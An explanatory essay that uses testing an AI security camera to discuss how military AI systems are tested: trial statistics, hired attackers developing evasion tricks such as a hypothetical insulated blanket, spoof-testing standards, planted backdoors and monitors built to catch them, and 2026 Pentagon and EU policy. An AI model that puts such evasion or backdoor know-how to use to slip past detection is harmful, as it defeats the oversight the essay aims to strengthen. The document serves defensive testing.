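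Testing eight approaches doesn't lower the 95% confidence as long as one failure stops the purchase. A camera with a 5% miss rate for even one approach then has less than a 5% chance of passing. The confidence would be lower if the owner accepted the camera for whichever approaches it passed and covered the rest with guards. If the true miss rate were 5% for all eight, the camera would have about a 33% chance of passing at least one test by luck.

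Even a good camera can easily fail the zero-miss rule. One that misses 1% of intruders has less than a 1% chance of completing 472 trials without a miss. The owner could instead allow one miss in 93 trials for each approach, which gives the same confidence. That takes 744 trials and raises the good camera's chance of passing to about 11%. The owner has to choose between these rules before the first trial, because adding trials after a miss until the result looks acceptable would make the confidence level meaningless.

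Different people should run the trials on different nights to keep the results independent. If the owner wants separate results for dry and wet weather in both summer and winter, there are 32 combinations to test, which takes 1,888 trials and about 157 hours.

### What does it cost to beat the camera?

Hired attackers should get a camera of the same model, its manual, a full description of its defenses and, say, two weeks to develop adaptive attacks. They should report how much time, money and skill a successful attack took, and how many attempts it required.

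A trick can be much harder to find than to repeat. For example, the team might need nine days to discover that a $60 insulated blanket hides a person from the camera, but a teenager could then repeat the trick in five minutes. Nine days of expert work may be more than a thief would put into one warehouse. But if 10,000 sites use the same camera, the trick is worth a great deal to whoever finds it, and everyone who hears about it later needs only the blanket.

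An ISO/IEC standard has a related concept, *attack potential*, which measures an attacker's capability given their knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. The standard warns that different testers may get different error rates with the same kind of fake, and that another laboratory may be unable to reproduce the results.

Two teams searching separately can give a rough estimate of how many tricks remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds six tricks and the other finds five, with two in common, for nine in all. If every trick were equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, the estimated total would be 6 × 5 / 2 = 15, which leaves six that neither team found. But some tricks are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find those, so the true total is probably higher.

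The camera's maker shouldn't run these tests or help design them, as Evolv allegedly did for its scanners. Certifiers of face and fingerprint systems try to prevent such involvement. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, requires accredited laboratories to do the testing. For software-only products, the laboratory has sole access to the system during the test and may not share the test images with the vendor.

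### Guards, breakdowns and the old patrol

A camera only raises an alarm, and somebody has to respond to it. If the camera detects 95% of intruders and the guards respond properly to 80% of true alarms, the site stops 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of intruders. A better camera that detects 99% would raise this only to 79%, while better guards who respond properly to 95% of alarms would raise it to 90%. Testers should therefore send in people posing as intruders without telling the guards. They should also cancel some alarms to see who acts on them anyway, as happened at Kenwood High School, where the police came even though trained staff had canceled the false alarm.

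*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a plan by the US Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for a test system that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. The comparison is needed because a strong model may still make a team perform worse. The system must also simulate damaged networks and run automated attacks.

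Users may also refuse to rely on a system that did well in simulation. Josh Wallin, who wrote *Safe and Effective*, described such a case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. A DARPA program for aerial dogfights easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board, the pilots switched it off in response to many of the novel maneuvers that had excited its developers.

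The owner of an AI security camera can rehearse its failure in an afternoon. Testers cover the lens, cut the network cable, shine a lamp into the camera and flood the system with cases it can't decide, while the owner times how long a guard takes to reach the fence. Some failures are less obvious than a dark screen, so the National Academies committee recommends monitors that track an AI system's performance during use. Testers can make the model fail on purpose, as if an attacker had planted a backdoor, and check that the monitor detects the failure.

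The camera should then run alongside the patrol for a month or more, with the patrol still in charge. This measures false alarms well. If the camera raises 15 false alarms in 30 nights, and they occur independently, the true average is below about 0.8 a night at 95% confidence, which meets the limit of one. A parallel run is much less useful for measuring misses, because at a site with two attempted break-ins a year, there is an 85% chance that 30 days will pass without one. The owner therefore has to send in more test intruders to see whether the camera catches people the patrol misses.

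All these results go out of date, so the owner should retest the system after a new software version, a new lens, a new building that casts a shadow on the fence, or news of a trick that worked elsewhere. The list of these triggers should include who is responsible for retesting and which tests to repeat. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements of fake detection useless, and that testers often can't replay old recordings because many such systems use additional sensors. An ordinary camera is easier to retest, because the owner can replay recordings of all 472 trials after every update and repeat a smaller number at the fence.

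### What a pass leaves unproven

If the camera passes every step, the owner can be fairly confident that, in the weather and seasons of the trials, it misses fewer than 5% of people for each of eight ways of approaching. At a 5% miss rate, a thief who tries ten times still has about a 40% chance of getting past the camera at least once, although each detected attempt may end in arrest.

The trials don't show how the system would handle a ninth way of approaching. The outsiders and the hired attackers looked for one, so if it exists it is probably not obvious, but the thieves have more than two weeks to look and can share what they learn. The trials also can't rule out a backdoor in the software, so the National Academies committee recommends protecting the training data and monitoring the system in use.

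### What institutions ask for

Many of the nine steps overlap with recommendations from the institutions mentioned here, though none of them prescribes all nine. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of talks. The practices include testing under conditions as close as possible to real use, deliberate attacks on data and models, fail-safe modes, and another search for hazards before a system moves to a new setting.

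The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which it defines by their use. Under *Article 15* (European Commission), the makers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not set an error rate or a number of trials.

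| Document | What it contributes on attacks | Pass mark | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies study, 2023 | Close cooperation between attackers and testers, and monitors during use | None | Advice to the Air Force |
| Model practices, 2024 | Tests of deliberate attacks and fail-safe modes | None | Voluntary |
| *Safe and Effective*, 2025 | Measurable goals and shared simulations of adversaries | None | Advice to the Pentagon |
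| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Common names for attacks and attackers | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to poisoning and evasion | "Appropriate" level | Law, but doesn't apply yet |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023 | A separate error rate for each kind of fake | None | Voluntary, unless a buyer or certifier requires it |
| FIDO requirements, 2025 | Tests with 14 kinds of fake | 7% or 15% success for each kind | Condition for a certificate |

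The FIDO rules are the most useful model for the perimeter camera, because they turn the ISO/IEC standard into a pass-or-fail test. A laboratory tries 14 kinds of fake on 15 people. For a login component, each kind may succeed in at most 15% of attempts at the lower levels of certification and 7% at the higher ones. For systems that compare a selfie with an identity document, the limits are 7% for each kind and 4% overall. The FIDO Alliance also measures how often the system accepts an ordinary stranger, but notes that resistance to a dedicated attack can't be judged from this rate.

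The rules have also changed as attacks have changed. A draft from early 2018 allowed some kinds of fake to succeed almost half the time. The group lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, but added the easier 15% level a year later. In 2023, it added deepfake videos to the tests.

The FIDO test still proves less than people might assume from the certificate. Even if one kind of fake fails on all 15 people in the test, it might work on up to 18% of the wider population, at 95% confidence. The larger problem, according to the ISO/IEC standard, is that testers could easily define tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint with current materials, and the error rates for those wouldn't carry over to the next new material.

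### What changed in 2026

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in June EU governments gave final approval to a delay. According to Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into products from August 2, 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that features which only assist users or improve performance will no longer automatically count as high-risk safety components, provided their failure wouldn't endanger anyone. The rules might not cover the warehouse camera at all, since it detects people without identifying them. The act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have covered the Marines' robot.

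The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has moved to adopt AI faster. A January 2026 strategy memo listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding (Department of War, 2026). The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and called for the newest commercial models to be available to the forces within 30 days of public release.

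Some Pentagon rules do require realistic tests. Under the January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the department's operational test office evaluates whether the weapons it oversees met rigorous testing standards in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. But the directive isn't a statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. The test office also oversees fewer programs than it did. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 weapons efforts on one fast-track path, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which cites the Government Accountability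 Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines for responsible AI are only a memo. For a report in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, as the guidelines recommend. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten officials can't represent more than 300 projects, but officials on a project close to deployment should know whether anyone will monitor the system.

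### How much testing is enough?

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Lopez quotes him in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* as saying that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks".

Delay can also do harm. Suppose a company's warehouses face 100 attempted break-ins a year and the patrols miss 20 of them. Adding cameras that miss 5%, independently of the guards, would reduce the number missed to one. Six months of extra testing would then mean nine or ten more break-ins. Wallin fears that process will slow the Pentagon down if it tests a personnel administration program in the same way as a weapon. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led its AI center, warns that AI which isn't updated during a war will become outdated, and that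 the enemy will corrupt it.

Whether the camera joins the patrol or replaces it makes a large difference to this argument. If q is the share of intruders who know a trick that always works, the camera alone misses

0.05 × (1 − q) + q

of them. This is better than the patrol's 20% only while q is below about 16%. If the patrol stays, and the guards are as careful as before, adding the camera can't raise the miss rate above 20% even when every intruder knows the trick. An owner can therefore add a camera after fairly modest testing, but needs far more evidence before sending the guards home.

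The January memo relies on rapid feedback from the field to find problems. That should work for false alarms and clumsy software, because users notice them, but it works badly for misses, because nobody reports an intruder who goes undetected. The 30-day target also leaves little time for testing. A week of trials, two weeks of attacks and a month alongside the patrol would take the warehouse about seven weeks, and that is for one camera with one job.

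Good testing may delay programs less than its critics fear. GAO notes that problems discovered during tests have contributed to delays in weapons programs, but finding those problems earlier would be a better remedy than testing less. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO recommends bringing in testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and collecting user feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. War on the Rocks argues that commanders will only use AI that has passed a test they trust, and the behavior of the pilots who switched off the dogfighting program supports that view.

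Others would restrict some uses until the evidence improves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in April 2026 that Congress should require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to defenses that must react faster. The group also wants makers to demonstrate robustness and disclose known failures before they win a contract. Its best argument is that autonomy is most useful when communications are jammed or events move too fast for people, and in those conditions nobody can step in if the system meets something unfamiliar. The expert group behind the model practices likewise recommends caution, pause and review until states have more experience.

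This kind of limit makes most sense when a mistake can't be undone, as with lethal force. But five seconds is hardly enough to check a target, and the group itself warns that people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the system recommends. Since no test can prove robustness, a contract could more realistically require, for example, that two teams fail to beat the system in two weeks.

People make mistakes too, so tests should compare the AI system's accuracy with theirs. In Army evaluations from 2024, the Pentagon's Maven system identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%, according to War on the Rocks. Relying on Maven alone would have been a poor choice then. AI has become much better since, but the Pentagon has published no newer comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether it would still be a poor choice today.

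A middle course is to rely on the system more as evidence accumulates. This fits Shanahan's view that testing should continue throughout a system's life, and Wallin's that different uses need different tests. At the warehouse, the camera might at first only give the guards extra alerts. After enough successful drills, the guards would patrol every two hours instead of every hour, and later only when the camera raised an alarm. If the camera failed a drill, they would return to the earlier schedule. This approach provides some protection early and limits the harm if the camera fails, but it is slow. With one surprise drill a week, 59 drills take more than a year and cover only one way an intruder might approach.

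It also has a weakness. A thief who discovers the blanket trick while guards still patrol every hour has good reason to wait until the patrols stop. A quiet first year may mean that the camera works, or that someone is saving the trick. The owner also has to be able to go back to using guards, which is difficult once they have found other jobs. Keeping a few of them on irregular rounds would cost money every night, but a thief who could beat the camera would still have to get past them.
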